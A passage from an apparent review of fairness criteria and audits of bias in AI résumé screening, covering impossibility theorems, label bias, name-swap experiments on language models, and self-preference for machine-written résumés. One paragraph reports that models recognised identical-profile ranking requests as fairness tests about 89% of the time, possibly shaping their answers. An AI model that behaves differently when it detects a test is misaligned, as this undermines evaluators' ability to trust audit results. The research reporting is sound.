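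To compare the criteria, Cole worked through hypothetical cases with 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 openings. In one, the test predicted performance equally well in both groups, but the minority group had lower average scores and performance. Selecting the applicants with the highest predicted performance admitted 4.5% of the minority group, compared with 13.3% under Thorndike's criterion and 16.4% under equal opportunity. In another case, the test predicted performance less well for the minority group. About 16% of minority applicants could have succeeded, but none of them were selected when selection was based on predicted performance. Under equal opportunity, 17% of minority applicants were selected, and the expected success rate among everyone selected fell only from 81% to 75%. These results depend on the numbers Cole chose, which were modeled on patterns common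 in studies of college admissions.

Research on formal criteria largely stopped after 1976. Cole wrote in 2001 that three decades of work had produced no analysis that could establish fairness beyond dispute. Several of the researchers had concluded that choosing between criteria depended on values, which statistics could not settle.

### Why the criteria can't all hold

The modern debate began with COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both were right, and that a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates (in the data, 51%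 for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants).

The proof needs only one equation. In hiring terms, it becomes:

odds that someone who passes is qualified = odds that an applicant is qualified × (pass rate of the qualified / pass rate of the unqualified)

If a screen passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds. In group A, half the applicants are qualified, so the odds that someone who passes is qualified are 1 × (80/20) = 4, a probability of 80%. In group B, 30% are qualified, so the odds are (30/70) × (80/20) ≈ 1.71, a probability of 63%. Because equalized odds requires the ratio of pass rates (80/20 here) to be the same for both groups, passing applicants can be equally likely to be qualified, as predictive parity requires, only if the groups start with the same odds. The exception is a screen that passes no unqualified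 applicants in either group. Everyone who passes is then qualified, so predictive parity holds even if the screen rejects an equal share of the qualified applicants in each group.

The employer in the example could achieve predictive parity by raising the cutoff for B. Suppose the higher cutoff passed 48 qualified and 12 unqualified applicants from B. Then 80% of those who passed would be qualified, the same as for A. But the screen would reject 42 of B's 90 qualified applicants, or 47%, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.40.

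Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, an equal average score for the qualified applicants in both groups, and an equal average score for the unqualified ones. The last two are versions of equalized odds for scores. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, y the average score of its qualified members and x the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so:

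p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

For group A, this gives x = 1 − y. For group B, it gives x = 0.43 × (1 − y). If x and y must be the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that every qualified applicant scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. Nearly meeting all three also requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. The theorem covers any scoring method, so replacing the software with recruiters doesn't avoid the conflict.

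Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants than the other. If qualified applicants in both groups pass at one rate and unqualified applicants in both pass at a lower one, the group with the larger qualified share will have a higher selection rate. Both criteria can hold in this pool only if the screen passes qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which would make it useless.

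*On Fairness and Calibration* shows that a calibrated model can also meet one constraint on errors, such as equal false rejection rates, but the result is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. An employer would have to ignore what it knows about some applicants. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve without calibration, since the employer can use a different cutoff for each group, as Hardt and colleagues propose. In the United States this raises a legal problem, because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment-test scores by race.

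If an employer does nothing about fairness, its screening model will usually come closer to calibration than to the other fairness criteria. According to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), ordinary training favors calibration, and the closer a model gets to the best possible predictions, the more strongly it violates equalized odds and demographic parity. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a vendor has worked on fairness. The scores are also calibrated only to the training labels, whatever those labels measure.

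### When the labels are wrong

In the example so far, the employer's records correctly identify who is qualified. Now suppose that half of B's applicants are qualified, the same share as in A, but the records list 60 of those 150 people as unqualified, perhaps because the records come from managers who underrated similar employees. The screen treats the 60 like other unqualified applicants and passes 20% of them.

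The screen then rejects 18 of the 90 qualified people whom the records identify and 48 of the 60 whom they miss, a false rejection rate of 44% (66 of 150). An auditor who relies on the same records will still calculate 20% (18 of 90).

| | A | B, from the records | B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 350 | 90 | 150 |
| Qualified but rejected | 70 (20%) | 18 (20%) | 66 (44%) |
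| Unqualified but passed | 70 (20%) | 42 (20%) | 30 (20%) |
| Qualified share of those who pass | 80% | 63% | 74% |
| Thorndike's ratio | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.76 |

In the audit, the screen meets neither equal opportunity nor equalized odds. The other two criteria in the table, predictive parity and Thorndike's ratio, are more dangerously misleading. Calculated from the records, both make the screen look too generous to B. An employer who responded by raising the cutoff for B would reject even more qualified applicants from B. Thorndike warned in 1971 that the discussion of fairness had wrongly assumed that the measure of performance was unbiased.

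The errors also make the conflict between criteria look worse than it is. The true share of qualified applicants is 50% in both groups, so the impossibility theorems don't apply. A screen that passed 80% of the truly qualified and 20% of the others in each group would meet demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once.

Kusner and colleagues make a related point using arrest records, which partly reflect where police patrol. Enforcing equal opportunity on such records doesn't remedy the unfairness already in them. They propose predicting from traits that group membership doesn't affect, but to do that an employer would need to know how the records became biased.

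Demographic parity is the only one of these group criteria that doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels can't distort it. But the impact ratio is 0.76 whether the records are right or wrong, so an auditor can't use it to check the records.

### Measuring who was wrongly rejected

Equal opportunity is the criterion that measures whether a screen rejects qualified people from one group more often than from another, provided that "qualified" means actual ability, not what the employer's records show. Demographic parity compares pass rates among all applicants, qualified or not, and predictive parity covers only those who passed. Equalized odds includes the same comparison as equal opportunity but also compares how often unqualified people pass, so a screen can fail it without rejecting anyone who is qualified.

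The false rejection rate itself matters as well as the gap between groups, because a screen that rejected 90% of the qualified applicants in both groups would still satisfy equal opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about not being treated as one should be. Even if the labels are correct, the 88 qualified people the example screen rejects could make the second kind of complaint.

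To calculate false rejection rates, an auditor must know each applicant's group, whether they passed, and whether they were qualified. Employers often don't know applicants' groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that neither group criteria nor measures based on counterfactual fairness can be applied directly when demographic data is incomplete. It is even harder to find out whether rejected applicants were qualified. Predictive parity is easier to check because employers see how some of the people who passed perform in the job.

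A correspondence test avoids the problem by using applications designed to be equally qualified, so nobody has to measure ability. With real applicants, an employer could take a random sample of those its screen rejected and assess them properly, for instance with a work trial that assessors grade without knowing anyone's group. The sample can be small if the labels are badly wrong. In the example, the screen rejects 186 people from B, and the records list 18 of them as qualified. If the records were right, a random sample of 50 would contain about five qualified people. Because 66 are actually qualified, it would contain about 18.

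## Experiments that change only the name on a résumé

A correspondence test measures discrimination by submitting applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Researchers invent applicants, give some of them names common among Black Americans and others names common among white Americans, and count the callbacks. Because they assign the names at random, the two sets of applications are equally good on average, so a gap in callbacks too large to be chance must come from the names.

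The classic example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, which sent invented résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with white-coded names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. If 6.5% is the rate for Black-coded names, the impact ratio is 0.67 (6.5/9.7), well below the four-fifths threshold.

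Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger test, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap at 1.6 points in favor of white-coded names after adjusting for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points. That paper also cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Screening software therefore has to be compared with recruiters who are themselves biased.

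The test is easier to run on a language model than on an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field experiments generally use résumés that are similar but not identical. A model that handles each request separately has no access to the first résumé when it processes the second, so researchers can change only the name. They can repeat this hundreds of thousands of times at little cost.

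### Ranking by text similarity

Embedding models can match résumés to a job description by turning each document into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three such models, all built on the open model Mistral-7B, with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions across nine occupations. Each résumé appeared under 80 names, 20 for each combination of race and sex, all with the surname Williams.

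The top 10% of résumés passed for each job description. Wilson and Caliskan tested, for each model and occupation, whether one group passed significantly more often. In their summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests (14 of 27), women's names in 11.1%, and neither in the rest. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men did worst, and white men had the advantage over them in every test.

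The 85.1% figure is a share of tests and doesn't measure the size of the disadvantage, since with this many résumés even a small gap can be statistically significant. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* to measure how severe the disadvantage was. They compared white and Black men under one of the models, GritLM, and advanced the top 50 candidates in each ranking. The impact ratio averaged 0.763. It fell below 0.8 in 55.4% of rankings and below 0.666 in 20.7%. In the most extreme ranking it was 0.042, with 48 places going to one group and two to the other.

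These figures probably overstate the severity. The calculation always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so random variation can only lower the ratio. If a coin toss decided which group got each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48% of rankings. Real rankings differ from coin tosses because copies of one résumé get similar scores, but the comparison shows that the 55.4% figure can't be read as the share of rankings with discrimination. The consistent direction of the original tests is better evidence of a disadvantage for Black men.

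It is less clear that race was the cause. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Matching names by frequency in a different way could change which race was favored in most tests, so the models may have been responding partly to how rare a name was. A Black applicant with a rare name would be rejected either way, but a vendor would need to know the reason to fix the problem.

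Names can also change a similarity ranking without favoring any group. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes a simulation with pools of invented candidates who had different qualifications but all shared one name. When the researchers replaced it with another shared name, no candidate gained a name advantage over the others, but the top candidate changed in 17% of pools of 10 and 45.5% of pools of 50.

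### Scores by race and sex combined

A general-purpose language model can grade a résumé directly. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned each applicant's name and drew the work history, education and skills at random from real distributions.

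Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. An analysis of race alone would have missed most of these differences. Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because the high scores of Black women offset the low scores of Black men.

Small gaps in average scores can still change who passes. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that about 6% of Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing. Those who dropped from 80 to 75 would miss a cutoff of 80. About 35% of applicants met that cutoff. Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to meet it than similar white men, while Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely and white women 1.4 percentage points more likely. If white men passed at 35%, the impact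 ratio for Black men compared with Black women would be about 0.92, so an audit based on the four-fifths rule would not flag the difference.

In the later journal version of their study, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and found differences of roughly one to three percentage points in the chance of passing. Their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

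### Real applications under new names

Invented résumés tend to be simpler and more uniform than real ones. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead started with real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district. According to an earlier version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, each of the 801 applications included a résumé and a transcript of a recorded video interview. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities chosen at random.

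The models rated each version from 1 ("definitely would not hire") to 5 ("definitely would hire"). They gave slightly higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. In a supplement covering 11 models, Gaebler and colleagues report that these gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, and that the differences would be largest if only applicants rated 5 were hired.

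To check whether the wording of the task explained the result, Gaebler and colleagues rephrased the prompt for GPT-3.5, left out the interviews, and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The gaps varied only modestly. They suspect that the cause is post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behavior, partly to reduce bias. That would explain why the gaps run opposite to those of human employers, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

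### Counting the pairs that get different answers

Gao and colleagues compared the most models, fourteen released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real job postings, mostly for entry-level positions at large American companies, and created four pairs of fictional applicants for each posting. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names, one white-coded and the other Black-coded. Each model evaluated every applicant separately and gave a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to offer a phone screen.

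Each of the 24,024 pairs has four possible outcomes. If both applicants get a yes or both get a no, the pair adds nothing to the gap. The evidence lies in the discordant pairs, where only one of the two passes. For GPT-3.5, there were 1,396 of these. The white-coded name passed in 953 and the Black-coded name in 443, so the gap is:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, discordant pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

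χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing makes the estimate more precise, because a weak résumé is weak under both names and drops out of the comparison. The 95% margin of error here is about 0.3 points. It would be about 0.9 points for two unrelated groups of the same size if half of all applicants passed.

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favored white-coded names. Of the other 13, nine favored Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, would no longer be significant after a correction for the number of models tested. A similar comparison by sex, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models, found that GPT-3.5 favored men, ten models favored women and two favored neither. The table gives both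 gaps, in percentage points, for six of the models. Negative numbers mean that the model favored Black-coded or female names.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

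The gap measures a group's average advantage, not how often a name changes the answer. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points, but gave different answers for the two names in 3,643 pairs (15%). Roughly 2,180 of those answers favored the Black-coded name and 1,460 the white-coded one, so most of the changes canceled out. Comparing two names coded for the same race would show how many of these changes are related to race.

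*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) also found that models often favor women. Seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare.

### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues think the direction of bias changed between model generations. They suggest that early models reproduced the bias in their training text, that post-training then pushed later models past neutrality, and that the newest are moving back toward zero. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with a gap of +2.12 points in GPT-3.5, −0.61 in GPT-4o mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4 mini. But the evidence for the first stage comes only from GPT-3.5, and other researchers got different results from that model. In Gao and colleagues' test, it favored men and white applicants. It favored women in the other two studies, but it penalized only Black men in An and colleagues' test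 and rated Black applicants above white ones in Gaebler and colleagues'. The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the model's age alone can't explain the direction of its bias.

The results disagree partly because the researchers asked for different things. A similarity ranking compares texts without explicitly judging whom to hire, and any post-training against discrimination may have little effect on it. Wilson and Caliskan's pool also contained many copies of the same résumé, so even a tiny effect from the name could decide which copies passed. Applicants in a real pool differ in more than their names, so there are fewer near-ties that a name could decide.

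A single model can appear to favor different groups on different tasks. Keita and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by about 1% to 3%, but the male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording. In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. These results don't contradict the finding that models often pass more women, because a higher salary estimate doesn't get a candidate through a screen.

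*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) directly tested the effect of the question's format. It gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same profiles under different names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, profiles with Black-coded names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. For yes-or-no decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out an average gap much above half a point.

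This result is reassuring about names, at least for these five models and 12 hiring profiles, but one of the models could still have a modest gap. Gao and colleagues found a 1.04-point gap in favor of Black-coded names for Qwen3.5-397B, which was also among the five.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first in a ranking gained 0.11 places, an effect at least about as large as any they measured for race or sex. If a test always listed one group first, this effect would look like discrimination. They also found that models gave tied ranks to every set of identical profiles shown side by side. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time. The models may have tied the profiles because they had no preference, because they recognized the test, or because identical candidates deserve equal ranks. The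 researchers had to mix in candidates of different quality to get usable rankings.

### How much a score gap matters

The effect of a gap in scores depends on how selective the screen is. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower because of the names on its résumés. The table shows what happens at three cutoffs.

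| Share of A who pass | Share of B who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

With the same model and scores, an employer that interviews half its applicants would hardly notice the gap, while one that interviews 1% would fall below the four-fifths threshold. Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted 56% of candidates, so their yes-or-no test provides little evidence about screening for a job with hundreds of applicants per opening.

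A gap in percentage points can also mislead, because its relative size depends on how many applicants succeed. The 3.2-point gap in the 2004 experiment meant a third fewer callbacks for Black-coded names, because callbacks were rare. The 3.01-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B, in the other direction, would be a reduction of only 6% if half the applicants passed. Comparing gaps in points is therefore a poor way to judge whether a model is more or less biased than human recruiters.

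### Adding realistic context

Many of these tests use short prompts, while a real employer would probably tell the model about the company and how selective to be. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that gaps were close to zero with simple prompts, but that adding such details could create a gap. They tested commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet as well as open ones, and always included an instruction not to discriminate.

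The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B went from 2 points to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, differences in interview rates reached 12 points, and wherever context produced a gap, it favored Black over white applicants and women over men. Meta's page includes language about diversity, but the gap remained after the researchers removed that language.

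The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and found that none of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex.

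Adding context does not always have this effect. An and colleagues added real job postings to GPT-3.5's instructions and found much the same gaps as without them. But Karvonen and Marks's results are a good reason not to assume that a model that shows no bias on a short prompt will show none in a deployed tool. That caution also applies to Vohra and Ravikiran's test, which deliberately used minimal prompts. No study has yet shown whether the newer models would stay neutral if the prompt described the company and asked for the top 10% of candidates.

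Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models internally. They located the patterns of activity that distinguish Black from white and male from female applicants, and set these to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1 point, and most of the models lost little general ability. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't use it.

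### What a name can't test

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) notes that a name can suggest age, class and region as well as race and sex. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles for Vohra and Ravikiran's test, warns that Hispanic-coded names may also suggest that someone was born abroad. Researchers also tend to pick highly distinctive names to make the signal clear. The name alone probably has a smaller effect for the many Black applicants whose names reveal little about their race.

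Those applicants may still be identifiable from the rest of the résumé. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from the real teaching applications and had GPT-3.5 rate them again. The impact ratios changed relatively little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex accurately from what remained. So a screen can pass a name-swap test and still treat groups differently, and detecting this requires experiments on other parts of the résumé.

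Giving both résumés the same qualifications makes a name-swap test convincing, but it also limits what the test can detect. The career-gap filter in the earlier example rejected 35% of qualified women and 15% of qualified men. In a name-swap test, the man's and woman's résumés would have the same gap, so the filter would treat them identically and the measured difference would be zero. The test measures only the response to a name, so it can't provide a false rejection rate or show whether a screen is worse at recognizing ability in one group's real applications.

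The screening products employers use may also add other steps to a language model. A vendor might delete names before scoring, extract only job titles and skills, or combine the model's score with questions that automatically disqualify some applicants. Any of these steps could remove a name effect or add a different bias. Wilson and Caliskan point out that many hiring systems are proprietary and that independent researchers lack the access to test them. Until vendors grant that access, results for GPT-3.5 or Claude can suggest what to look for in a product, but can't show whether it rejected anyone because of a name.

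## Experiments that vary qualifications and other signals

In a name-swap test, both applicants have the same qualifications, so a model that chose between them at random would show no bias on average. To test whether a model selects the better applicant, researchers need pairs in which they already know which applicant is better.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés that differ in qualifications, using 186 real job postings. They split each posting into required and preferred qualifications and had a language model write a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The better résumé in each pair has every qualification the other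 has and at least one more, so nobody has to decide whether a degree outweighs two years of experience. A résumé counts as better if it meets more of the listed qualifications, which may not mean the candidate would do the job better.

Nine models compared the résumés and could pick one or decline to choose. The researchers also tested equal pairs, where the right response is to decline. To make these, they reworded the same résumé and added different signals of race or sex to each copy. The table shows five of the nine models. The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini, and the last column covers only software-engineering jobs.

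| Model | Picked the better résumé, one qualification apart | Picked the better résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

When two résumés differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B picked the stronger candidate less than half the time because it often declined to choose. Across all unequal pairs, it picked the weaker candidate about 2% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B rarely declined and picked the weaker candidate in roughly 18% of pairs. Which model would reject more qualified people depends on what the employer does when the model declines to choose, since declining does no harm if a recruiter reads both résumés.

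Larger and newer models did better, so today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes than these. But when Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with real, anonymized résumés from a Reddit forum, accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points.

When one candidate was better, the models wrongly chose weaker candidates of each race and sex at similar rates. This result is reassuring, and it is the closest the experiment comes to testing equal opportunity. Group differences did appear when the candidates were equally qualified. When the résumés signaled race and sex through awards or memberships, the models wrongly picked white men over an equal candidate 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. Most models also picked white men least often when they had to choose, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

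Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers have overcorrected for bias. The signals may also explain part of the gap. One was an award from a "National Association of" professionals from a given group, and many readers would find an association for white professionals odd or objectionable, but not one for Black professionals.

### A model that gives everyone a high score

A screening model can also look fair because it barely distinguishes between applicants. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of eight free chatbots on three invented résumés for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. Grok 3 was unbiased by the usual standard on the finance and human-resources résumés, giving every racial and gender group the same average score as a copy with no name.

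Webster then had the models score each nameless résumé against the other two jobs. For the human-resources job, GPT-4o gave the human-resources manager 83 out of 100, the fraud applicant 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all three jobs, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok 3's.

A further test suggests that Grok 3 was responding to finance terms. For the finance job, it gave a score of 15 to a polished résumé from someone who had only worked in the service industry. It gave 92 to a similar résumé with many finance terms that made no sense in context, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Mistral's Magistral gave the two résumés 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low scores.

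Three main résumés are too few to rank the chatbots, and Grok 3's score of 15 shows that it could tell some applicants apart. But the experiment exposes a weakness in bias audits, because a screen that gives everyone the same score can meet demographic parity and equal opportunity without identifying the qualified applicants.

### Bias, consistency and validity in the same models

Language models can also give the same résumé different scores on different runs. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured this for two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and their speed makes them attractive for screening. JEV screened 1,000 CVs in about five minutes, while the GPT models took two to three hours.

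Each model scored 572 real CVs from 11 occupations seven times. The top five in each occupation made the shortlist. The researchers compared each run's shortlist with the one based on average scores. A single run left out 30% of the average-score shortlist for GPT-6 Luna, 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3% for JEV and none for Laya.

They then added one line to each CV, giving either a name or an explicit sex, ethnicity or region of origin. With GPT-6 Luna, adding "Asian" as the ethnicity pushed 50% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five. That figure alone overstates the effect of ethnicity, because adding "White" pushed out 39%, and running the model again with no change would have removed about 30%. Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant average effect on scores. JEV showed many, but it was so consistent that even tiny effects were detectable. The largest was 0.37 points out of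 100, in favor of applicants from Africa over those from North America.

Random variation of this kind doesn't favor any group on average, but it still denies some applicants an interview for no good reason. An employer can reduce it by averaging several runs, which costs more.

A consistent screen can also be inaccurate. On a second dataset of 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, each labeled as a fit or not, Ul Haq and colleagues calculated each model's AUC, the chance that the model scores a random fitting pair above a random non-fitting one. Laya, the most consistent model, reached 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.65, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.64 and JEV 0.63. With cutoffs tuned on other data, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54% of the fitting CVs, and GPT-6 Luna and JEV each rejected a little over 40%.

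These results are much worse than those of the best models in Castleman and colleagues' test, even though the GPT models are newer. Real CVs differ in many ways at once, which makes the task harder, and some of the labels may be wrong. This dataset can't show whether the wrongly rejected candidates came disproportionately from one group, because its creators replaced the candidates' names with a female placeholder.

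### Separating qualifications from proxies

In real applicant pools, groups can differ in experience and education as well as in names. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to separate the effects of these differences on a model's scores. They used American population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that sex, race, education, experience, names and home states were related roughly as they are among real workers.

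Imagine a software developer called Emily with six years of experience. If she had been a man, she might have been called Daniel and had seven years of experience. Being a man could then change her score along three paths:

- **Qualifications:** the score changes because of the extra year of experience, or a difference in education.
- **Proxies:** the score changes because of the name Daniel, or a different home state.
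- **Direct effect:** the score changes even if the qualifications and proxies stay the same.

The effects of the first two paths can depend on which one changes first, so Yu and colleagues averaged the two orders. The three effects add up to the total difference in scores between men and women. For GPT-4o mini and software developers, on a scale of 0 to 100, the result was:

total (−0.03) = qualifications (+1.63) + proxies (−0.78) + direct (−0.88)

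Men gained 1.63 points from having more experience or education, but lost about the same amount through the other two paths. The model favored women over men with the same qualifications, which happened to offset the men's advantage. An audit that compared average scores would therefore find no difference between men and women.

Yu and colleagues ran 120 such analyses for sex and race, covering different models, occupations and résumé formats. In six, the total effect was close to zero because the direct effect canceled the effects through qualifications and proxies. In 53, qualifications and proxies both had significant effects. The gap came only from qualifications in six cases and only from proxies in another six. Most of the effects were below three points.

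The qualifications path may still be unfair. Yu and colleagues treat it as potentially lawful because American employers can defend a gap that results from job-related requirements. But if women have less experience because of career breaks, the missing year may make little difference to how well they do the job. The résumés also represent people who already work in these occupations, so the data omit anyone whom earlier screening excluded.

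The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 analyses without photos, and concluded that models infer sex or race from other details and use what they infer. But a model that infers sex from a name is responding to a proxy, so that effect should be counted on the proxy path. If the analysis accounted for everything on the résumé, there should be no direct effect left. The researchers sorted names into broad types, states into four regions and education into three levels, so some of the "direct" effect may come from details that these categories miss. Few men have typically female names, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of being a man from the effect of having a man's name.

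Photos give a model direct evidence of sex and race. In eight of 20 comparisons, adding an AI-generated photo noticeably increased the direct effect. The most extreme case was InternVL2-8B, an open model that accepts images. Its scores for construction laborers favored men by 0.1 points without photos and by 7.2 points with them. The photos may have differed in other ways, such as hairstyle or glasses, but the results are a strong reason not to include them.

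### Preference for machine-written résumés

Applicants increasingly use language models to write résumés that language models then screen. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models rewrite the opening summary, leaving the work history, education and skills unchanged. Each model then compared its own version with the original and picked the stronger candidate.

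GPT-4o picked its own version 98.8% of the time, and most of the other large models did so more than 96% of the time. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no such preference, picking its own version 48.4% of the time. After adjusting for writing quality, Xu and colleagues report a bias of 67% to 82% across major models. Bias here is the difference between how often a model picks its own version and how often it picks the human's, so a bias of 82% means it picks its own 91% of the time and the human's 9%.

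Some of this preference may be reasonable. The human-written summaries ranged from three words to 1,216, and a model's summary of the whole résumé could easily be more useful than a three-word one. The statistical adjustment relied on features such as sentence length and word choice, which may not capture usefulness. Xu and colleagues also had people judge some of the summaries, and found that the models chose their own even when people thought the human-written one was better. But that check used only 30 pairs for each of three models.

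The bias may also be toward machine writing in general. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to Llama 3.3 70B's, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not consistently prefer their own to other models'. If most screening models behave like those two, applicants don't need to guess which model an employer uses, but those who write their own résumés are at a disadvantage.

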